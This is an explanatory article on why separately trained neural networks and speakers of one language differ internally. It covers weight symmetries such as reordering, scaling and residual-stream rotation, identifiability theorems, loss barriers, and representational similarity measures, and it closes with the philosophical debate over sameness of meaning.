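# Why separately trained neural networks, and people who speak the same language, differ inside

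## What it means to compare two trained networks

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units joined by connections. A training procedure uses examples to adjust the strengths of these connections until the network gives the right answers. Running the same procedure twice from different random starting points usually produces two networks that perform about equally well but whose connection strengths look nothing alike. People seem to be a similar case. Two fluent English speakers understand each other easily, yet nobody knows how to match the cells and connections in one speaker's brain with those in the other's. Whether such systems share anything inside depends a good deal on the level of detail one examines and on what one counts as the same.

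### Units, weights and training

The units of a network are arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and the last holds the output, such as a score for each digit from 0 to 9. The units in between are called hidden units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that gives its strength. To find the value of a hidden unit, the program multiplies each incoming value by the weight on its connection, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. For a whole layer the rule is *h* = *σ*(*Wx* + *b*), where *x* is the list of incoming values, *W* the table of weights, *b* the list of constants, *σ* the fixed function, and *h* the list of activations, which is the layer's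 representation of the input.

Training sets the weights. The program runs some examples through the network, compares the outputs with the right answers, and calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error and repeats this with more examples, often many times.

The weights in a network cannot all start with the same value. Dive into Deep Learning's *Numerical Stability and Initialization*, a textbook chapter, explains why with a network that has two interchangeable hidden units. If both units start with the same weights, they produce the same activation and receive the same correction, so they stay identical however long training lasts and the layer works as if it had a single unit. Random starting weights prevent this. A number called the random seed determines them, along with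 the other random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. With a new seed, each unit starts with different weights and receives different corrections. The opinion article *Measuring Neural Network Similarity* (2026) notes that two runs need not reach the same final weights even when their scores are similar.

*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) describes two networks trained to learn the boundary of an ellipse. Both reached an accuracy of about 0.99. Each hidden unit defines a straight line in the plane, and the network combines these lines to form the curve. But hidden units with the same number had lines with different positions and slopes in the two networks.

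AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. If Google DeepMind trains it again from a new random seed, both networks will play superbly, but any given connection in the first, such as the one from the twelfth unit of one layer to the fortieth of the next, has no obvious counterpart in the second. Two English speakers differ even more, because they learn from different examples as well as having different starting points. No two children hear the same sentences. The philosopher W. V. Quine compared people who share a language to bushes trimmed to the same outward shape but with different branches inside.

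Two networks can share knowledge without having the same weights. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) describes training a small network on the probabilities that a large one assigns to each possible answer. The small network gains much of the large one's ability, even though it has fewer weights and so can't be a copy. Part of the difficulty in comparing networks is that, as the paper remarks, people tend to equate what a trained model knows with the values of its weights, which makes it hard to see how the knowledge could stay the same while the model changes form.

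### Levels of comparison

One wiring diagram can serve several functions. *Measuring Neural Network Similarity* gives the example of a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, which computes the logical operations AND, OR or XOR depending on its weights. XOR means "exactly one of the two": the output is 1 when one input is 1 and the other is 0. The same wiring also allows more than one way of computing XOR. Suppose that every unit is either on (1) or off (0). Three networks with weights set by hand, A, B and C, then have these activations in their two hidden units:

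| Inputs | Hidden units of A | Hidden units of B | Hidden units of C | Output of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

In network A, the first hidden unit switches on when at least one input is on, the second switches on when both are, and the output switches on when the first hidden unit is on and the second is off. Network B is A with its hidden units swapped. In network C, the first hidden unit switches on when only the first input is on, the second switches on when only the second input is on, and the output switches on when either hidden unit is on.

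The lowest level of comparison is the weights. The connection from the second input to the first hidden unit has a positive weight in A, so that input helps switch the unit on, and a negative weight in C, so it helps keep the unit off.

At the next level up, we compare single units, which match if they respond to the same inputs. The second unit of A matches the first unit of B because both switch on only for the input 1, 1, but C has no such unit.

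Representational geometry is the set of distances between whole patterns of activation, regardless of what individual units do. A gives the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same pattern, so the distance between them is zero, and it gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) different patterns. C does the opposite. For two networks that classify photographs, one might ask whether both place cats nearer to dogs than to trucks. Researchers have devised dozens of measures for such comparisons.

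Larger networks also have features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable part of a task. In one much-studied task, a language model completes a sentence in which two named people go to a shop and one gives the other a drink. The model must supply the recipient's name. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites earlier findings that two sizes of GPT-2 use the same circuit for this task, while the Pythia family of models uses a different one.

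Networks can also be compared at a level above circuits, by the method they use to solve a task. Sun and Toneva studied the task of checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. One method sorts the list and compares it with 1, 2, 3 and so on. Another looks for duplicates, since ten numbers from that range with no repeats must include all ten. They wrote six procedures of these two broad types and built 100 networks for each, with varied architectures and weights. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Two networks in this collection can therefore share a method even if all their weights differ, and equally accurate networks can use different methods.

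Finally, two networks can be compared by their behaviour. Saying that they "perform alike" can mean that they score alike or that they give the same answer every time. Two classifiers that are each right 99% of the time may be wrong about different pictures. ChessBase's *Winning starts with what you know* reports that separately trained versions of AlphaZero strongly prefer different but equally good replies to the Ruy Lopez opening.

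Inference between these levels mostly runs one way, from weights to behaviour. Two networks with the same architecture and the same weights agree at every level, but matching behaviour guarantees little about the levels below it, as A and C show. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) adds that when outputs differ, the representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference. Two networks can have identical hidden activations and still produce different outputs, because the weights leading out of the hidden layer can differ.

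### Three meanings of "incomparable"

Someone who calls two networks incomparable may mean only that units with the same number do different things in each. This is true of the two ellipse networks, and of A and B. But it is a weak claim, because units are numbered arbitrarily and we should expect such mismatches.

A different claim is that the parts correspond after a translation. For A and B the translation is a swap, but it can be more thorough. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) explains how this works in networks that only multiply and add. Such a network turns an input *x* into hidden activations *h* = *W*₁*x* and then into an output *W*₂*h*. If *Q* is any invertible table of numbers, replacing *W*₁ by *QW*₁ and *W*₂ by *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ leaves the output the same for every input, because the two changes cancel in the product. The hidden activations, however,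 become *Qh*, and each new unit may carry a blend of all the old ones. A search for matching pairs of units would then find none, even though the two sets of activations correspond perfectly, since *Q*⁻¹ recovers the old ones exactly.

The strongest claim is that no translation exists between two networks' hidden patterns. This is true of A and C, even though both compute XOR without error. A gives 1, 0 and 0, 1 the same hidden pattern, which therefore doesn't contain the information about which input was on. C's patterns do contain it, so no rule, however complicated, can turn A's patterns into C's. Nor can any rule turn C's patterns into A's, because C gives 0, 0 and 1, 1 the same pattern and A gives them different ones.

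Braun and colleagues prove something similar on a larger scale. In their simple networks, the solutions to a given task that keep the weights as small as possible all share one geometry, which the training data determine, and any two of them differ by at most a rotation or reflection. The remaining solutions can have almost any geometry. In one of them, the hidden activations for a set of items trace the outline of an elephant, although the task was to place the items in a hierarchy. Braun and colleagues call these solutions "non-identifiable and noncomparable". They also reshaped the activations of a trained handwritten-digit network for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing its answer to any training image. Because they built these examples deliberately, their work shows that such networks exist but not how often training produces one. Before they changed the digit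 network, its activations were grouped by digit.

Translation can also work in only one direction. Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one solution's activations from another's. They predicted orderly solutions well from loose ones, but the reverse predictions were poor, because loose solutions also carry information that the task does not need and the orderly ones have dropped. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the neuroscientist Alex Williams makes the general point that a good prediction shows that one system contains the information needed to reconstruct the other, but not that the two organise that information in the same way.

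### Which differences to ignore

Whether a translation exists between two networks depends on which translations one allows. A and B count as the same network only if the order of the units doesn't matter. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that every claim about representations depends in the same way on which transformations are allowed. They apply this argument to the widespread idea that networks represent properties as directions in the space of activations. Such a claim, they say, is incomplete until its author specifies which transformations only redescribe the same representation.

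A comparison of two networks can ignore any of three sets of transformations, each of which includes the one before. On a street map, isometries shift, turn or flip the map and keep all distances the same. Similarities can also resize it, which changes distances but preserves angles and the ratios between distances. Affine transformations can also stretch the map in one direction or slant it, so a square can become a parallelogram. Angles can then change, but straight streets stay straight and parallel streets stay parallel. Ignoring a wider set of transformations makes more pairs of networks count as the same, so a match is less informative.

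A measure that ignores all invertible linear transformations can be too permissive to tell networks apart. Yao and colleagues cite a 2019 result from Kornblith and co-workers. Suppose that a layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs, say 200 units and 100 photographs, and that in both networks no photograph's pattern is a weighted sum of the others. Then some invertible linear transformation carries one set of patterns exactly onto the other, so the measure will rate the two networks as identical, whatever they do. The strictest measures compare absolute distances, which will almost never match between networks of different sizes trained with different objectives. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis proposes that different AI models converge on a shared representation of the world. Yao and colleagues therefore think nobody can judge whether it is true until its defenders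 specify which equivalence they mean.

Context and architecture both limit the choice of what to treat as equivalent. Klabunde and colleagues observe that what should count as equivalent varies with context. If each axis has its own meaning, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright", a rotation changes more than the description. Yao and colleagues add that the architecture sets a minimum. If a change to the weights leaves the output the same for every input, then a claim about what the model computes must still hold after that change. Their example is the attention mechanism in language models, which depends on products between two kinds of vector, queries and keys. Stretching the keys along one axis and shrinking the queries to match leaves every product unchanged but alters the angles between the keys. KeyDiff, a memory-saving technique, discards keys according to those angles, so it could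 discard the keys for different words in two copies of a model that compute exactly the same function.

Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights and that the angles in it are facts about a real object. But they argue that such a fact belongs to those weights and the procedure that produced them, and that anyone who attributes it to something more general must first show that it stays the same across seeds and training runs. Researchers can test this in artificial networks if they have enough computing time. They can't do the same with speakers, because nobody can raise the same child twice. Nor does anyone have a list of the changes to a brain that would leave a person's English unchanged, so even the lower limit is unknown for speakers.

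## When two networks differ only in how their parts are arranged

Mathematicians have identified many of the changes to an artificial network's weights that leave its output the same for every input. They call such a change a symmetry. Two networks that differ only by a symmetry are the same network written in two ways, however different their weights look. So before concluding that two trained networks differ inside, we need to know how much of the mismatch between them comes from symmetries.

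### Reordering, scaling and rotation

The simplest symmetry is reordering, which turned network A into network B above. As long as each unit keeps its connections, the next layer adds up the same products in a different order and gets the same totals. A layer of *n* units has *n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1 orders, or 6 for three units and about 10¹¹⁶⁶ for 512. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count more than 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent arrangements for a network with three 512-unit layers. For comparison, they put the number of atoms in the observable universe at 10⁸² or fewer. The random seed alone determines which of the equivalent arrangements a training run ends in.

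Whether a unit's weights can be rescaled without changing the network's output depends on the fixed function the unit applies. Many networks use ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Doubling the input to a ReLU unit doubles its activation, so doubling the unit's incoming weights and constant while halving its outgoing weights changes nothing downstream. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule that, for any positive number *α*, the incoming weights *w*, constant *b* and outgoing weights *a* can become *αw*, *αb* and *a*/*α*. The unit's activations may then be larger or smaller, but only because their scale has changed. Other networks use tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and has no scaling symmetry. But because tanh(−*z*) = −tanh(*z*), flipping the signs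 of a unit's constant and all its incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have a larger set of symmetries. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each word or word fragment in its input, and every layer reads from this list and adds something to it. Researchers call the list the residual stream. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, explain how to rotate it. If the list has 512 numbers, it marks a point in a space of 512 dimensions. Apply one rotation to all the weights that write to the stream, and the reverse rotation to all the weights that read from it. Every layer then receives exactly what it received before. The only step that might interfere is a rescaling of the list before each layer reads it, but this divides by the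 list's overall size, which no rotation alters. (Many models also multiply each number by its own learned factor at this step. Those factors have to move into the next set of weights first.)

A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable angles. It can mix every unit of the stream with every other and leave no matching pairs, as *Q* did in Braun and colleagues' simple networks. Single units matter in an ordinary hidden layer in a way they don't in the stream, because the fixed function acts on each number separately and rotating the numbers first can change the result. For example, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

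### When the same function requires the same weights

In 1992 the mathematician Héctor Sussmann proved that for one type of network the list of symmetries is complete. The network has one hidden layer of tanh units and computes

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁ tanh(*w*₁·*x* + *b*₁) + … + *aₙ* tanh(*wₙ*·*x* + *bₙ*),

where *wᵢ*, *bᵢ* and *aᵢ* are the incoming weights, constant and outgoing weights of unit *i*, and *s* is a constant added at the output. Such a network is minimal if no smaller one computes the same function. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, lists the ways to fall short of this. A unit may have no effect because its outgoing weights are all zero. It may have the same activation for every input because its incoming weights are all zero. Or two units may have the same incoming weights and constant, perhaps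 with all the signs flipped, so that one could do the work of both. Sussmann's theorem is that if two minimal networks give the same output for every input, they have the same number of hidden units, and reordering and sign flips turn one into the other. A minimal network with three hidden units therefore has exactly 3! × 2³ = 48 equivalent sets of weights.

Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, prove the theorem again from one fact about tanh. If no unit in a collection is constant and no two are copies or mirror images of each other, then a weighted sum of them is constant only if every weight is zero. Subtracting one minimal network from another with the same output gives a constant weighted sum of all their units. If a unit in the first network had no copy or mirror image in the second, no other unit in the sum could cancel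 it, so its outgoing weights would have to be zero. A minimal network has no unit with zero outgoing weights, so each unit must have a copy or mirror image in the other network, with outgoing weights that exactly cancel its own in the subtraction.

Bioli and colleagues point out that the two networks only have to agree throughout some region of inputs, however small, because a tanh network's function in one region determines it everywhere else. A finite list of test inputs does not count as a region, however long it is. In *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, Fefferman and Markel extended the result to tanh networks with many layers. They had to assume, among other things, that no weight is zero and that certain ratios of weights are not simple fractions. Almost any randomly chosen network meets these conditions.

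If two networks covered by these theorems differ by more than reordering and sign flips, then either at least one of them has more capacity than it needs, or the two give different outputs for some input.

A network with more units than it needs can compute the same function with many different weights. If two units have the same incoming weights and constant, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so 3 and 1 work as well as 2 and 2, or 10 and −6. If a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can be anything. The 48 versions of a minimal three-unit network are isolated points, but Farrugia-Roberts proves that the versions of a network with redundant units form one connected set. Any version can be turned into any other through a series of straight steps that never change the output, and seven steps are enough if half the units could compute the same function. Exactly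 redundant networks are vanishingly rare among all possible weights, but Farrugia-Roberts notes that training does not pick weights at random and may tend to produce them.

ReLU networks can differ in a further way. For any number *z*, ReLU(*z*) − ReLU(−*z*) = *z*. Compare these two networks, each with three hidden units:

- ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(*y*) + ReLU(−*x* − *y*)
- ReLU(−*x*) + ReLU(−*y*) + ReLU(*x* + *y*)

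Subtracting the second from the first leaves *x* + *y* + (−*x* − *y*) = 0, so the two networks agree for every input. Neither can do without any of its units, because the function bends along three lines and each unit supplies one bend. Yet no reordering or scaling turns one network into the other, and no rule translates their hidden patterns in either direction. The inputs (−1, −1) and (−0.5, −1.5) both produce the pattern 0, 0, 2 in the first network, but in the second they produce 1, 1, 0 and 0.5, 1.5, 0. If the signs of the inputs are reversed, the second network gives both the same pattern and the first gives them different ones. So two networks can compute the same function and still be incomparable inside in the strongest of the three senses above.

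This example works only because the three sets of incoming weights happen to cancel exactly. Otherwise, the second network would need up to two more units to make up the difference. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four mechanisms that can give a ReLU network symmetries beyond reordering and scaling. It also shows that in suitable architectures a sizeable set of weight settings has none of these extra symmetries. It cites a proof by Rolnick and Kording that under certain conditions one can work out a ReLU network's weights from its outputs, up to reordering and scaling.

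Networks from two real training runs never compute exactly the same function, so we need to know whether networks with nearly equal functions also have nearly equal weights. In general, they need not. Bioli and colleagues cite sequences of networks whose weights grow without limit while their outputs shrink towards zero. But they also prove that if the networks' functions approach that of a minimal tanh network with the same number of units, their weights stay bounded and so must approach one of that network's equivalent arrangements. They give no rate, so we can't infer from the theorem how similar two networks' weights should be if their outputs differ by, say, 1%.

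### Two networks for exclusive-or

Graded versions of networks A and C from the table of on/off units above show how functions can part company where nobody has looked. Both have two ReLU hidden units, *h*₁ and *h*₂. The first, the sum network, has

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x* + *y*), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1), output *h*₁ − 2*h*₂.

The second, the difference network, has

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x* − *y*), *h*₂ = ReLU(*y* − *x*), output *h*₁ + *h*₂.

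| Input (*x*, *y*) | Sum network: *h*₁, *h*₂ | Sum network: output | Difference network: *h*₁, *h*₂ | Difference network: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both networks compute exclusive-or correctly on the four inputs where it is defined. At (0.5, 0.5), however, the sum network gives 1 and the difference network gives 0. No symmetry can relate them, because a symmetry preserves the output for every input. The weights also rule out a symmetry. Each unit in the sum network has incoming weights of the same sign, while each unit in the difference network has one positive and one negative, and neither reordering nor scaling by a positive number can change that.

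The inputs between 0 and 1 fill a square with the four binary inputs at its corners. Within this square, the two networks agree only along the four edges. The gap between their outputs widens steadily from the edges to the centre, where it reaches 1. Someone who tested only inputs in which at least one number is 0 or 1 would never find a difference. Neither network is wrong at the centre, because the task doesn't specify an answer there. The training examples for a large network also don't specify answers for most possible inputs, so two training runs can fit the examples equally well with different functions.

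### Putting two networks into the same arrangement

Researchers have tried to measure how much of the difference between real training runs is only arrangement by undoing the symmetries and checking what difference remains. A common test is to average the two networks' weights. If the arrangements differ, the averaged network performs badly, even when the two networks compute the same function. For example, averaging the sum network with a copy whose hidden units are swapped gives both units the constant −0.5 and the outgoing weight −0.5. The averaged network computes −ReLU(*x* + *y* − 0.5), which gives −0.5 for the input (1, 0) instead of 1. If the units are first put back in the same order, averaging changes nothing.

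To compare two trained networks, researchers move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and record the loss, a measure of error, at points along the way. The loss barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the average loss at its two ends. In 2021 Entezari and co-workers conjectured that reordering units would remove the barrier between most of the networks that ordinary training produces. Ainsworth and colleagues tested this with three ways of choosing the order: pairing units that respond alike to the same inputs, pairing units with similar weights, and adjusting the order to lower the loss of the averaged network. Finding the order that best matches the weights is intractable in general for networks with more than two layers. But a shortcut that improves the order one layer at a time runs in seconds or minutes, and it did almost as well as the method that needed the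 most computation.

Ainsworth and colleagues removed the barrier completely for simple networks that recognise handwritten digits. For ResNets, a standard design for recognising images, they removed it on a set of small photographs called CIFAR-10, but only after making the networks several times wider than usual. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the barrier fell by 67%. They concluded that reordering is a necessary part of the explanation but not all of it. They also constructed a pair of good solutions that no reordering connects, so when reordering does work, the training procedure must be part of the reason. Failing to remove a barrier is only weak evidence that no suitable reordering exists, because nobody can search all 10³⁴⁹⁸ arrangements.

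Two networks can compute different functions even when the barrier between them is zero. The method worked best on the widest networks, which also have the most spare units. In another experiment, Ainsworth and colleagues trained two ResNets on different mixtures of photographs. One network's data contained 20% of the examples from the first 50 classes and 80% of those from the other 50, and the second network's data had the reverse proportions. The two networks learned to answer differently, but after reordering, their average had a lower loss on the combined data than either of them. A low barrier shows only that the networks on the straight line between two arrangements also perform well.

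Reordering alone did much less for transformers, as one would expect if their residual streams can rotate. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, compared a search that could only reorder the stream with one that could also rotate it. Li and Shen then adjusted both networks at once instead of fitting one to the other, and extended the method to models with about seven billion weights:

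| Networks | Source | Barrier before matching | Stream reordered only | Stream rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | Theus and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2 models | Theus and colleagues | 4.35 | 1.58 | 0.41 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Li and Shen | 3.74 | – | 0.18 |
| OLMo-7B | Li and Shen | 8.10 | – | 1.53 |

For a language model, a barrier of 0.41 multiplies the perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, by about 1.5. A barrier of 4.35 multiplies it by 77. Rotation therefore accounts for much of the apparent difference between these models. But the small barrier for Pythia-6.9B overstates how well the two models match. Li and Shen chose the rotations by lowering the blended models' loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and also measured the barrier on WikiText. A blend of one-tenth of one model and nine-tenths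 of the other reached a perplexity of 9.72, better than either original (13.22 and 12.98), so the search had also tuned the blends to this kind of text. Measured from that blend to the worst one, the loss rises by 0.48 rather than 0.18. On other tests, the blends did much worse than the originals. The two-model blend of Pythia-1B answered 64% of science quiz questions correctly, against 84% for the original.

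The models in each pair differed in more than their seeds. One Pythia model in each pair learned from a collection of text called the Pile, and the other from the same collection without its duplicates. Li and Shen can't say why the OLMo barrier stayed so much higher, but they suggest that training data, starting weights and the course of training all matter.

### One rotation between language models

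McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, makes the bolder claim that separately trained transformers compute the same function and that their residual streams differ by a single, essentially random rotation. The main evidence comes from nine runs, with different seeds, of Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million weights. McCann trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of one run. Its encoder reads the activations and gives each of many features a strength, and its decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up one direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's strength. (Autoencoders themselves vary from one training to the next.) Explained variance measures how good the reconstruction is. It is 1 if the reconstruction is perfect, 0 if it is no better than always guessing the average, and negative if it is worse.

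When McCann applied the autoencoder to another run's activations, its score was negative from the third layer on. McCann then used one batch of text to fit the rotation that best mapped the second run's activations onto the first's. After this rotation, the same autoencoder scored between 0.85 and 0.99. The fitted rotations also looked random. Their average distance from no rotation was 31.99, compared with the 32.00 expected for random rotations in 512 dimensions. Their angles were also spread as widely as those of random rotations.

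The rotation is plausibly random, because typical starting weights favour no direction in the stream over any other, so there is no reason to expect two runs to line up. Theus and colleagues found a similarly even spread of angles when they matched vision transformers by their weights. But the distance from no rotation and the spread of angles can't by themselves distinguish a random rotation from a reordering of the units. A reordering that moves every unit is also exactly 32 from no rotation, and one that passes all 512 units round in a single ring has perfectly evenly spread angles. McCann ruled out reordering separately, because the nearest one was hardly closer to the fitted rotation than it would be to a random one. The randomness is still no evidence that the two runs match once one of them is rotated, because a rotation fitted to two unrelated sets of activations would probably look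 random too.

Another of McCann's results fits badly with a random rotation. McCann trained an autoencoder on each run and paired every feature direction in one with the closest direction in the other, without rotating either. At most layers the paired directions had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A random rotation in 512 dimensions typically leaves a direction with a cosine within about 0.04 of zero to its original. Even the best match among 4,096 random directions, as many as an autoencoder eight times the stream's width has, would average only about 0.16. A decoder has to rebuild activations in the same coordinates from which its encoder reads them, so if the activations have rotated, the decoder's directions must rotate too. McCann's explanation, that the decoders line up while the encoders read from a rotated frame, therefore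 can't be right as it stands.

Both measurements could still be correct. If the autoencoders all began with the same random directions and many of these barely moved in training, the directions would match because of their shared start, not because the language models had learned the same features. Training the autoencoders from different seeds would show whether this is the cause. If the cosines then fell to about 0.16, the random rotation would still be a valid finding and the 0.9 match would be an artefact of the shared start.

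McCann's work on a much smaller transformer, which learned to track nested brackets, is another reason to be cautious about the reconstruction scores. The autoencoder scored 0.98 to 0.99 on rotated activations from another run, but it also scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same averages and correlations as the real activations. A high score after rotation could therefore reflect little more than similar averages and correlations in the two runs. A stricter test is whether each feature responds to the same passages of text in both runs. In Pythia-70m, the correlation between a feature's strengths in the two runs averaged at most 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Rotation therefore reveals some real similarity between the runs, but even at the best layer, a typical feature's strength in one run accounts for only about a fifth of its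 variation in the other.

McCann searched for the reordering, scaling and rotation that would bring the weights of four of the small transformers closest to those of a fifth, but the weights never matched. The worst mismatch was more than 260 times the limit McCann had set in advance, although three of the four gave almost the same outputs as the fifth. McCann also used the fifth network to predict how much removing each component would damage the others, but the predictions correlated with the results at only 0.52 to 0.69. Sussmann's theorem does not cover transformers, but spare capacity is a likely cause here too. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text, and two of the fifth network's eight heads had large weights even though removing either made almost no difference.

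McCann also claims in the abstract that the rotation transfers steering vectors, directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The experiments don't test this. McCann applied unrotated vectors to other runs, where they had the wrong effects. That result is consistent with a rotation between the runs, but it doesn't show that undoing the rotation would make the vectors work.

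### Equal scores and unequal functions

Undoing symmetries can make two networks coincide only if they compute the same function, and equal test scores are poor evidence that they do. In an early demonstration, McCoy and co-workers took the language model BERT and trained it 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in their random choices, and they scored almost the same on ordinary test sentences. Their scores varied widely, however, on sentences built to catch a model that relies on shared words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", and some runs were much better than others at recognising this. Like the exclusive-or networks, the runs agreed where the training examples determined the answer and differed elsewhere.

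Disagreements also turn up on ordinary test examples. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained 20 pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair started with the same weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 before 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained identically on all ten digits. Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Sixteen of the 20 pairs matched within 10,000 weight updates, but the two networks in a matched pair still disagreed on an average of 3.06% of the test pictures.

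After 10,000 updates, the two groups of networks averaged 98.60% and 98.48% correct and disagreed on 2.74% of pictures, close to the maximum of 2.91% possible with those error rates. If Mutlu measured accuracy and disagreement on the same pictures, the two networks in a pair seldom missed the same one. Reordering, scaling or rotation cannot remove this difference, because these symmetries don't change a network's answers.

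The networks also differed inside. Mutlu compared two of their layers with centered kernel alignment, a measure of similarity that ignores reordering and rotation, and subtracted the average from 1, so 0 means perfect agreement. Matched pairs averaged 0.139. Part of this difference could still come from arrangement, because ReLU units can be rescaled individually without changing a network's output, and the measure does not ignore that rescaling. When Mutlu continued the shared training of five further pairs to 50,000 updates, the difference did not shrink. It averaged 0.153 after 10,000 updates and 0.190 at the end. The difference also did not depend on learning different digits first. In five pairs, one network learned all ten digits upright and then turned by 90 degrees, while the other learned them in the opposite order. All five pairs matched in accuracy but still had an average internal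 difference of 0.162.

Mutlu attributes these differences to the order of the early training. The order may contribute, but Mutlu did not train pairs that shared an order and differed only in their seeds, so we can't tell how much two runs with the same history would have differed anyway. A ReLU unit that is off for an example receives no correction from it, which could preserve traces of earlier training. Consistent with this, when the networks used LeakyReLU, a variant that lets a little of each negative value through, the difference after 50,000 updates fell from 0.155 to 0.115 and disagreement fell from 2.6% to 1.4% of pictures. But this comparison involved only five pairs, too few to rule out chance.

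Mutlu also tested whether one training history had left networks with less information about the digits. For each network in the original 20 pairs, Mutlu froze a hidden layer and trained a probe, a simple model that predicts the digit from the layer's activations alone. With 50 labelled examples of each digit, probes did 0.58 percentage points better on the networks that had learned 0 to 4 first. With 500 examples of each, the gap fell to 0.09 points. A simple probe could therefore extract nearly the same information about the digits after either history, though with few examples this was slightly easier in the networks that had learned 0 to 4 first.

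## Comparing how networks group and space their inputs

Two networks may have the same representational geometry, with the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart, even if no unit in one matches a unit in the other. An early test for this arose from a dispute between philosophers over whether two minds can have the same concepts.

### A dispute about sameness of meaning

The philosopher Paul Churchland held that what a mental state is about lies in its position in a space of activations, which has one dimension for each unit. On this view, two concepts are similar if their points are close together. Churchland suggested that people recognise faces by giving each one a position in a space with at least twenty dimensions.

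Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied in 1992 that this explains similarity only within a single space. Two brains have different numbers of neurons with different connections, so their spaces have different dimensions. Before anyone can match points across the two spaces, Churchland must explain when two dimensions mean the same thing, which brings back the problem of sameness of meaning. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), Fodor and Lepore gave the example of two people's concepts of Nebraska. One person believes that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has a dimension that the second person's lacks, and Churchland's theory doesn't determine how different this makes their concepts.

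*How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) compares two networks without matching the dimensions of one to those of the other. The method takes a set of *m* inputs and measures the straight-line distance between every pair of hidden patterns in each network, which gives *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances per network. It then calculates the correlation between the two lists. Shifting, rotating or reflecting a space leaves its distances unchanged, and multiplying them all by the same positive number does not affect the correlation. The networks can have different numbers of units, because the method compares only distances.

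Laakso and Cottrell tried this on networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample had readings of its light at many wavelengths. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. Three encodings presented the light readings as decimals, as binary digits or as bell-shaped bumps of activity across several units. The fourth gave only the sample's catalogue number. For each encoding, they trained five networks with three hidden units each, starting from different random weights.

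Networks with the same encoding had correlations above 0.87. Networks with different encodings of the light readings still had correlations above 0.8. In a second experiment, the number of hidden units varied from three to ten, and the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934. (Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task.)

The agreement between "species" is less surprising given that the encodings of the light readings were similar. The distances between the raw inputs correlated at almost 1 for decimals and bumps, and at about 0.6 between either of these and binary digits. The task also makes some agreement likely, since every successful network has to tell the same five groups of samples apart. But the networks did not simply copy their inputs, since in the second experiment hidden distances correlated with input distances at only 0.232 on average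 for networks that received light readings.

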